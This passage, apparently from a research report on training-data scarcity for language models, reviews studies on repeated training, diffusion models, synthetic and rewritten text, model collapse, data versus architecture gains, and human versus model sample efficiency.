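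Both comparisons used the customary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too weak for autoregressive models trained repeatedly on the same text. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested possible causes of diffusion's advantage by training models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. A plain autoregressive model averaged 46.8 per cent on six tests and a diffusion model 48.1. An autoregressive model trained with random parts of its input hidden scored 48.0, so hiding the input accounted for nearly all of diffusion's advantage. Ordinary regularisation helped the autoregressive model more, raising its score to 50.0 per cent with a weight decay of 0.5 and to 51.3 with light dropout.

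Gao and colleagues' finding on hidden inputs conflicts with both diffusion studies. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from hiding input tokens in autoregressive training, and Ni and colleagues saw a benefit too small to close the gap. The way the tokens were hidden may explain the conflict. Ni and colleagues hid a fixed share of tokens throughout a run, while Gao and colleagues drew a new share for each passage, as diffusion training does.

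*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gives the cleanest comparison. Its models have 257 million parameters and train on 100 million tokens, and each type is tested with both weak and strong weight decay.

| Loss on held-back text | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead of 0.28 disappears. The remaining difference does not show that diffusion is worse, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. The researchers also reused the autoregressive models' strong weight decay for diffusion, and a value tuned for diffusion might have worked better. Still, most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion with poorly regularised autoregressive models.

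The same paper tests masked-input regularisation, in which an autoregressive model predicts the next token twice for each passage, once from the full text and once with random tokens hidden, and training reduces both errors. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered loss by a further 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The headline benchmark result, a 10-point rise in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy rose from 45 per cent to 55 and guessing gives 50.

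### Whether the gains carry over to trillions of tokens

The finding that a few passes over the same text do little harm is the one most likely to hold for the largest models. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with tens of billions of unique tokens, and in Chai and Xiong's experiments the harm depended on the amount of text per parameter and hardly on model size. Developers now use more text per parameter than most of those runs did, which should reduce the harm from repetition. The exact number of passes that do little harm could differ, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout.

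The larger multipliers from regularisation and ensembles are much less certain. Kim and colleagues found similar multipliers at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve to each recipe, modelling its loss as a floor plus a term that shrinks as the amount of text grows. The terms shrank at almost the same rate, and the floors lay between 1.89 and 1.96. If the floors were identical, the multiplier would stay the same for any amount of text. But at 30 trillion tokens, about 19,000 times their largest dataset, their curves imply that a constant multiplier of 5.17 would lower the loss by only about 0.04, which is less than the spread of 0.07 between the fitted floors. It is therefore impossible to tell from the curves whether the gain would persist at that size.

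A different formula gives a very different picture of large datasets. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes a law called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

N and U are again parameters and unique tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for having little text is the same for every model. SoftQ puts the shortages of parameters and text in the same bracket, so the penalty is small for a small model, which could not have used more text anyway, and grows with model size. SoftQ predicted the losses of runs with 400 million tokens from runs with fewer, with a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for the older formula. If this pattern holds, adding compute raises the marginal return on new text, which is necessary for the claim that the bottleneck moves from compute to data. But SoftQ puts the lower limit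 on loss at 0.31, against about 1.9 in the curves of Kim and colleagues. Differences in tokenization could explain some of that gap but hardly all of it. Both formulas fit small runs well but imply very different losses at trillions of tokens.

The experiments also used a far larger surplus of compute than developers will soon have. The best single model in the table of multipliers used about 1,100 times the compute-optimal amount for its text. For 30 trillion tokens, that would mean 3 × 10^29 operations, six times the largest run that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028. Yu and Xiong forecast that developers will soon have a tenth of the text they need, which corresponds to only 100 times the compute-optimal amount. With less surplus, developers would make fewer passes or train smaller models, so they would have less overfitting to prevent and would probably gain less from preventing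 it.

The same difficulty is greater for diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes autoregressive training grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.17, slightly faster than the compute-optimal budget, which grows roughly as the square. Their formula gives about 4 × 10^31 operations for 30 trillion tokens, more than 700 times the projected run for 2028. Below that point a developer would do better with an autoregressive model, and stronger regularisation would move the crossover further away. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) extrapolate more favourably in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimating that a diffusion model of 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. That would take around 7 × 10^25 operations, which is feasible, but the estimate covers only when rereading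 starts to do harm, not whether the last several hundred passes would improve the model enough to justify the compute.

Loss on held-back text may also exaggerate the harm from repetition. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and found that its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after its loss had begun to rise, so stopping at the lowest loss would have been too early for those tests. The model had become overconfident, which raises the loss sharply whenever it is wrong, but the gap between its ratings of right and wrong answers was still widening.

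Some developers already work at the scale of these experiments, so the results apply to them without extrapolation. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves about 100 million tokens, and Ni and colleagues consider 10 billion realistic for some programming languages. A developer training a model only on such a collection could already make many passes over it, regularise strongly and train an ensemble. But more passes cannot supply facts or skills that the collection lacks, and neither can having a model rewrite the text, unless that model learned them elsewhere.

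## Training experiments with synthetic and rewritten text

Developers can also use spare computing power to generate new training text. One language model, the generator, writes the text, and another, the student, trains on it. The practice is common. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) that the makers of Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens for that dataset alone. In most controlled experiments, students learn more from a mixture of human and generated text than from repeated training on the human text alone. The size of the gain depends heavily on the tests and the baseline.

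### Ways of making new text from old

Suppose a web page mentions that the US military developed the Delphi method, a way of pooling experts' forecasts, in the 1950s and 1960s. A generator that rephrases the page keeps the meaning but changes the wording, perhaps to "American military researchers devised the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s". It may also fix the grammar and delete stray text left over from copying the page.

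A generator can turn a page into an exercise. SynPro, Yu and Xiong's rewriting method, turned a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method into a question and answer. Other generators produce tables, tutorials or mathematics problems.

Textbook generation departs further from the source text than rewriting does. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters about them. A model given the keywords "Delphi method", for example, would have to supply the facts itself.

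A generator can also learn how human documents relate to one another. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one to write the second of two similar documents when given the first. Given a forum post reviewing coffeehouses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. On another attempt, it wrote a promotional article calling the baristas at one café amazing, although the post had described them as average.

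### Comparisons with repeated and fresh text

Yang and colleagues trained their generator only on the text available to the student. They first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on that text, then continued training it on the pairs, and then had it write a new document for each of many randomly chosen human-written ones.

In the smaller experiment, every run processed 200 billion tokens. The baseline student read 10 billion unique human tokens 20 times. The student with synthetic text read the same human tokens 12.5 times and 75 billion generated tokens once. A third student, the upper bound, read 200 billion different human tokens. In the larger experiment, every run processed a trillion tokens. The first two students had 50 billion unique human tokens, and the second also had 125 billion generated tokens. The team had only 482 billion unique human tokens for the upper bound, so that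 student read them about twice.

SynPro trains its generator, which has a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. One reward is for well-written text and another is for faithfulness to the source. A third, called data influence, favours text that would help the student at its current stage:

r = L(x, M) − L(x, M′)

L(x, M) is the student's loss on the generated text x, and L(x, M′) is its loss on x after a little training on a separate reference set. If that training makes x much easier to predict, training on x should improve the student on the reference set by a similar amount. Each time the student stopped improving, Yu and Xiong retrained the generator and added a new batch of text. They gave each student a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text, the shortage they expect at the frontier.

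The table gives average test scores in per cent. The two methods used different tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Method and student size | Unique human tokens | Repeated human text | With synthetic text | Far more human text | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, 3 billion | 10 billion | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 42% |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, 3 billion | 50 billion | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 48% |
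| SynPro, 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 79% |
| SynPro, 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 106% |
| SynPro, 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 124% |

In the fourth row, a student trained on 2.2 billion tokens of human text and rewritten versions of it slightly outscored one trained on 56.8 billion different human tokens. Yu and Xiong estimate that SynPro made the human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating it did in the three settings shown. For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, training and running the generator took 19 per cent of the total chip time.

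The scores on individual tests make this result less surprising. The student trained with rewritten text led by about five points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but trailed by more than three on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues. Much of SynPro's text consists of questions and answers, and the reference set for its influence reward is a collection of instruction tasks, so some of the gain probably comes from practice with the format of the tests. But the student also predicted ordinary web text better, with a loss of 2.771 on held-back pages, compared with 2.855 under repetition.

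The 48 per cent in the larger experiment also overstates the benefit of synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises with loss, on held-back web text. Synthetic text gave about half the improvement of the upper bound in the smaller experiment, but about a sixth (0.02 out of 0.12) in the larger one. So the benefit for predicting ordinary text shrank sharply when the student had more human text and more compute, even though the share on question tests held up.

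Repeating text is also a weak baseline unless the developer regularises strongly. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) first trained a student model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with weight decay and the number of passes already tuned, and got a loss of 3.55. They then had Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss to 3.41, about as much as having 1.48 times as much human text would, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help.

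Arranging the generated text differently raised the multiplier further. It reached 1.64 when the researchers joined all the rewrites of a document to the original in one very long "megadocument", and 1.80 when they split the original into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece led to the next. All three methods also lowered the estimated limit for an ensemble by at least 0.12, so they provide a benefit that averaging several models does not. But the multipliers are well below SynPro's. The difference in tuning may explain part of the gap, although the two papers also measured the gains differently, one by loss and the other by test scores.

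### Repairing poor pages and choosing a format

Developers discard most web text as too poor for training, but rewriting can recover some of it. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) started with 72 billion tokens, of which a quality filter accepted only 7.2 billion. It trained a small generator to rewrite the whole collection faithfully, then added the best 7.2 billion rewritten tokens to the accepted text. Average scores on 22 tests rose by 14.5 per cent for a student model with 400 million parameters and 4.7 per cent for one with 1.4 billion. In a separate run with twice as much text of each kind, scores rose by 3.7 per cent for a student with 2.8 billion parameters. Nearly two thirds of the accepted rewrites came from pages that the filter had rejected, so RePro expands the supply partly by recovering human information that would otherwise be discarded.

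The paper also reports a two- to threefold gain in "organic data efficiency", which is how far rewrites could enlarge the good part of the dataset before scores fell. This measure is narrower than SynPro's multiplier, since it does not mean that the rewrites were worth that much fresh text.

In Niklaus and colleagues' study, the instruction given to the generator mattered most. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half human-written and half rewritten, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on a strong human-written web dataset averaged 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, while turning them into tables gave 14.8 and into mathematics problems with worked solutions 15.3. Web pages were not in short supply, so the differences reflect the quality of each token. The result also depends on which tests are included, since tables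 raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag.

A generator with a billion parameters was large enough. One with 27 billion scored slightly lower, at 14.8, and using larger student models did not change the pattern much. Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely the generator followed instructions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the format of the mathematics problems every time, but it often began them with identical text. SmolLM2, a small open model, completed only 68 per cent of its solutions, yet student models learned more from its output.

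Student models generally did best on a mixture, though studies disagree about the proportions. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text. Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models, found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30 per cent. They measured loss on human writing, which favours training text that resembles it, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests that often reward question-and-answer practice. Kang and colleagues also report that models trained on a mixture with a third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Their web text was unfiltered, so the generator removed some of the poor material that a filter would have removed.

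### Where the new information comes from

It seems odd that a model can learn more from text that another model derived from the same documents. Let W stand for facts about the world, D for a collection of human text, and S for text written by a generator that has learned only from D. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. S therefore cannot contain more information about the world than D does.

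The theorem does not limit how much of D a student learns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical information theory does not account for this because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who knows only the rules still has a great deal to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play well by playing against itself, with no human games.

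Restating information adds no facts, but it helps by making the existing ones easier for the student to absorb. SynPro's results support this explanation, because its gains depended on staying close to the source. Without the faithfulness reward, the student with 400 million parameters closed 39 per cent of the gap instead of 79. Kim and colleagues found that the order of the text matters too, as a megadocument worked slightly better with the original after the rewrites than before them. They suggest that a student learns more from reconstructing a detailed document from looser versions than from the reverse.

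A generator can also add knowledge from its own training. Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on trillions of tokens before it rewrote Kim and colleagues' 200 million, so their student model may have learned information that wasn't in the original text. This is useful to developers of small models but does little for those at the frontier, who have no stronger model to generate text with. In the RePro experiments, a 30-billion-parameter generator that wrote questions and answers led to higher scores on world knowledge than faithful rephrasing did, but lower scores overall.

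Knowledge borrowed from the generator probably doesn't explain all the gains. Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text helped more when they made the student five times larger, even though this reduced the generator's advantage. The finding that small generators work as well as large ones is weaker evidence, because developers also train small generators on huge collections of text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining provides the clearest evidence because its generator was trained without any outside text.

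The remaining source is selection, in which a developer generates many versions of a passage and a judge picks the best. The developer can train on those or reward the generator for producing more like them. This uses computing power to search for useful text, and the judge's choices add information. Choosing one version out of eight adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Yu and Xiong also tested SynPro with a generator built from the student's own earlier version, and it still closed 68 per cent of the gap. But its judges included an outside quality-scoring model and another trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini, so some knowledge came from outside the student. A program that checks answers can also do the selecting, as when developers reuse successful rollouts as training text.

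### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied model collapse, the decline in successive models trained on their predecessors' output. According to the summary of their account in *Context Collapse* (2026), models first lose rare material and later produce a narrow range of outputs that no longer resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can cause the first stage. If a word makes up one in a million words of human text, a sample of a million words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that only counted the words in that sample would never produce the missing word, so every later model would lack it too.

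Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the outcome depends on what happens to the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarizes the research since then as showing that models get worse without limit when each new set of generated data replaces the old, but that the damage stays bounded when the new data is added to the old.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only estimates an average from n samples and then generates n samples for the next model. Each round of sampling adds an error with variance s²/n. If the new samples replace the old ones, these errors add up, and after t generations the variance is t × s²/n. If the samples accumulate, the newest set is only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for only 1/t as much. The variance is then

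(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × s²/n

and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the original variance by 100 and accumulation by 1.63, even though human data is by then only 1 per cent of the total.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) describes a similar contrast in repeated training of GPT-2, a small, early language model. The model collapsed catastrophically when each version was trained only on documents generated by the previous one, but improved when each round also included new human-written documents.

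Some theorists are more pessimistic about mixtures. According to *Context Collapse*, one analysis found that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues point out that such results come from simplified mathematical models and small experiments. In their own runs, with up to 200 billion tokens, they saw no such decline from rephrased text. They did see some of the predicted harm from textbook-style text, especially when it made up most or all of the data. However, these runs were single rounds of training, and collapse is mainly a danger over many rounds.

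Recent work suggests that both the share of synthetic text and its quality matter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that repeated training on mixtures of human and synthetic text is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that varies with the task. *DataOrchestra* (2026) compares student models trained on 20 billion tokens. For two existing rewriting methods, replacing half of the rewritten text with good human text improved results, while using randomly selected human text helped less reliably. The paper's own method did better than either mixture by rewriting only the passages that needed it.

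A developer who rewrites a known collection can keep the originals and control the ratio of original to rewritten text. That is harder with text from the web, where generated pages carry no label. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the usual remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels for it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* studies the case where new human data arrives mixed with generated data and nobody can tell them apart. It finds that collapse is still avoidable, but the result applies to a simple statistical model, not a language model.

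### What synthetic text can stretch and what it cannot supply

The multipliers from these experiments would delay a shortage of human text but not prevent it. If demand grows 2.24-fold a year, as in the earlier projection, a multiplier of 1.48 delays the shortage by about six months and one of 5.2 by about two years. Those two multipliers come from student models with 300 million and 400 million parameters. Experiments with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining went up to 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and the method's weaker results in predicting ordinary text at that size suggest smaller gains at the frontier. Small specialised collections may benefit more. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) uses generated text to teach an existing model the contents of such collections, which it would otherwise learn very inefficiently.

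Rewriting helps least with coverage, because rewriting existing text cannot add information that nobody recorded. A model can work out consequences of what people have written, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and a reliable check can confirm them. But when it goes beyond its source, it may be wrong. An automated check found factual errors in 8.7 per cent of the synthetic documents from Yang and colleagues' larger experiment, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents.

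## Studies that separate the contribution of data from that of model design

Experiments with rewritten text change a model's training data but not its design. Historically, data and design have improved together, so comparing an old model with a new one does not show which mattered more. If most past gains came from better text, a shortage of it threatens progress more than token counts suggest, but if they came from better design, developers may find ways to manage with the text they have.

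### Old recipes on new text

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that varied training data and model design separately. They took seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. A recipe covers the model's architecture, the starting values of its parameters and the rules for adjusting them. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on copies of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

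Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of data and model design, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

They reported the results as compute multipliers. An improvement's multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. For example, if a model trained on the 2019 text needs 10^19 operations to reach a score and one trained on the 2025 text needs 8.3 × 10^17, the multiplier is 12. That was their result for text at the largest budget, and the multiplier for model recipes was 3.7.

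Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models. But multipliers compound, so counting doublings is fairer. The better text was equivalent to 3.6 doublings of compute and the better recipes to 1.9, so text accounts for about two thirds of the total.

Upgrading the text and the recipe together brought a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding one number for the text and one for the recipe explained 88 per cent of the variance in test scores. Both findings can be true because the compute needed to gain another point differs from one collection of text to the next, so scores can add up even when savings in compute do not multiply.

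Patel and Han acknowledge several limits to their experiments. Their largest runs used about 400,000 times less compute than Llama 4 Scout. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity. Large models can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave them so little that they would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Many design changes since 2019 also helped keep very large runs from breaking down, which is no benefit to runs too small to have that problem. Patel and Han closely tuned only the peak learning rate, and they suspect that the true uncertainty about the recipes is wider than their error bars.

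The experiment's most important limitation for the question of a data shortage is that most of its collections are selections from Common Crawl, and it did not test synthetic text or expert writing. The 12-fold gain therefore came largely from choosing better pages from a finite stock, and a developer can discard the worst pages only once. Patel and Han say that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text could not extend the stock, but that they have no particular reason to expect this.

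### Estimates from the historical record

Other researchers infer progress from how much less compute each year's existing models need to match earlier ones. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI collects these estimates. The best known, by Ho and colleagues, is 3-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 64. Others have central values between 3 and 20. At 3-fold a year, the gain over six years is 729-fold, about fifty times the joint gain in Patel and Han's experiment.

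The intervals are wide because developers seldom disclose their compute and few tests stay useful for long. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold. The essay gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that several estimates near 3-fold agree only by accident, because some measure the cost of training a model and another measures the cost of running it.

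Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind such figures. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Undoing most of the changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Undoing all of them together, including the move from the older design described below, raised it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate effects predicts 21.7.

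They then looked for changes whose value grows with the size of the run. One is the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and carries a running memory, to transformers, the design behind most current language models. After they subtracted the unavoidable part of the loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The multiplier for this change therefore depends on the size of the run, and extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 it is 352. The other large change, the move to the balance of model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, had a multiplier of 3.7, and all the remaining changes together had one of 2.6. The product of the three is about 3,400, close to the 3,360 that the paper reports. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88 per cent of it.

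If this is right, a developer whose budget grows every year will measure rapid progress in efficiency even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. This kind of progress requires more chips. However, the calculation relies on a long extrapolation, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute.

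### Why the studies disagree

Patel and Han's results could not have shown either of the two large changes, because their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer and they gave every combination its own best balance between model size and text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets. They found published estimates of up to a 3-fold gain from better data, but judged them too uncertain and left them out of the total. Each study therefore excluded most of what the other found important. Both tested the smaller design changes in some form, and their results for these are fairly close, at 2.6 and 3.7.

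The choice of metric explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, while Patel and Han used tests. As in the experiments with rewritten text, loss is lower when the training collection resembles the text used for scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with equal loss did equally well on tests, even if they differed in size and in how much of the same collection they were trained on. To find what breaks this link, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to plot the loss on general text against the loss on correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way, whereas replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different design, barely moved it.

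A better design thus moves a model further along a curve, with lower loss and better answers. Better text can also move the model to a different curve, where the same loss goes with better answers. Measuring loss on a fixed collection misses that second gain. Test scores include it, but they also favor text that resembles the tests. In Patel and Han's results, for example, the Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents, code and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. These tests hardly measure the Pile's broader coverage.

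Even among measurements of loss, the estimated compute saving depends on the text used for scoring. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's models with leading open ones on unseen text. Magic's recipe needed 48 times less compute to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on private code, and 127 times less on worked mathematics. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving was larger on code (47 times) than on mathematics (15 times). Magic credits algorithmic efficiency, but it compared whole recipes, each with its own training text, so a different mixture of code and mathematics could account for some of the difference.

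The same problem affects the newest figures from the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years, after which it applied the accumulated research and the spare compute almost at once. That is plausible, but training on more or better code would also lower the loss on code, so the curve cannot confirm it.

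Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

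Patel and Han's experiment is good evidence that choosing better text did more than better recipes to raise small models' scores on easy tests after 2019, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest models. For those models, Epoch AI's essay gives weight to both explanations. It also offers a useful argument for data: capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, and design changes that help only with more compute cannot explain that.

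### How much more text models need than people do

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues more broadly that models have barely improved in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel puts the difference at close to a million-fold. For the largest disclosed datasets, which have 30 to 40 trillion tokens, the ratio is closer to 150,000 to 200,000.

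One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining before anyone was born. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold a trained network. But it could hold a very good procedure for training one, and Patel thinks evolution probably found one like this. If people need so little data because of how they learn, a better model design could in principle replace a great deal of data.

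A child also sees, touches and moves, and Patel estimates that this sensory input brings the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, a 40-trillion-token dataset is only 400 times larger. Patel argues that the extra input cannot explain human intelligence, because blind or deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But a blind child still hears, touches and moves, so this shows only that no single sense is essential, not that people could do without all of them. His estimate is also uncertain, as is any count of tokens in video.

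We can also compare what people and models each need to learn the next task, rather than for a whole education. A trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar file format from three examples in its prompt, through in-context learning, which doesn't change its parameters. For a task that fits in a prompt and resembles the training data, the gap with people may be small. But the model doesn't keep what it has learned unless the next prompt includes the same material. If prompts were enough, developers would have little reason to buy the practice data that Patel describes, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

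### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps today's models are simply too small. Patel puts the human brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a frontier model at about 5 trillion parameters. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an upper limit on what size can do. In a compute-optimal model, a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, so the penalty for finite size is b/a times the penalty for finite text. A model with unlimited parameters has no size penalty. It can reach the same loss with a text penalty 1 + b/a times as large, which means that it needs less text by a factor of

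(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The constants A and B cancel, so the maximum data saving from adding parameters is the same for any compute-optimal model. It is 8.5-fold with the original exponents, close to Patel's "factor of ~10", and 7.1-fold with the corrected exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues. Twenty times as many parameters, enough to match the number of synapses in the brain by Patel's figures, would cut the data needed by a factor of only about four.

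Patel's argument relies on the original formula, which adds the two penalties separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this fails when a model is very large or very small for its text. Like SoftQ, their formula puts both penalties in one bracket. They estimate its outer power, k, at between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main sets of runs:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

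Two models with the same loss still have the same sum inside the brackets, so the calculation carries over and only the exponents change.

The amount of text saved depends more on the starting point than on the formula. Llama 4 Scout, for example, had more than 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters. For the same compute, a hundredfold higher ratio means a model ten times smaller trained on ten times as much text. This multiplies the ratio of the size penalty to the text penalty by 10^(a + b), so removing the size penalty saves much more text. The last two columns of the table show how many times less text a model of unlimited size would need.

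| Source of the exponents | a | b | From a compute-optimal model | From one with 100 times the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | about 200 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 | about 160 |
| Videau and colleagues, runs from an earlier study | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 | about 160 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 | about 120 |

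Patel's limit of about 10 therefore holds for compute-optimal models but not for the overtrained ones that developers often sell. A 160-fold saving would cut 40 trillion tokens to 250 billion, still more than 1,000 times what a person hears and reads. If 100 billion tokens of sensory input are also counted, the remaining gap is only 2.5-fold. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation supports this conclusion for words alone, even with unlimited parameters. If sensory input is included, the conclusion depends on how many tokens that input is worth, which nobody knows how to measure.

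The gap need not hold back every use of AI. Patel notes that a developer pays for a skill once and then spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful learning can be profitable for common tasks. The gap is a greater obstacle for tasks that are rare or vary between workplaces, because they offer few examples to collect and few customers to share the cost. Any claim about whether automated researchers could raise sample efficiency is a forecast.

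### Catching up by copying outputs

Patel also infers the importance of data from how quickly rivals catch up. Citing Epoch AI, he writes that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can put questions to a leading model through its public interface and train on the answers, but it cannot copy the leader's training settings or architectural refinements this way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those were the main source of progress.

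Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed copy of an early language model called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Such figures normally leave out the compute used to train the original model, so a distilled model can look like an advance in efficiency even though much of the work was done in that earlier training.

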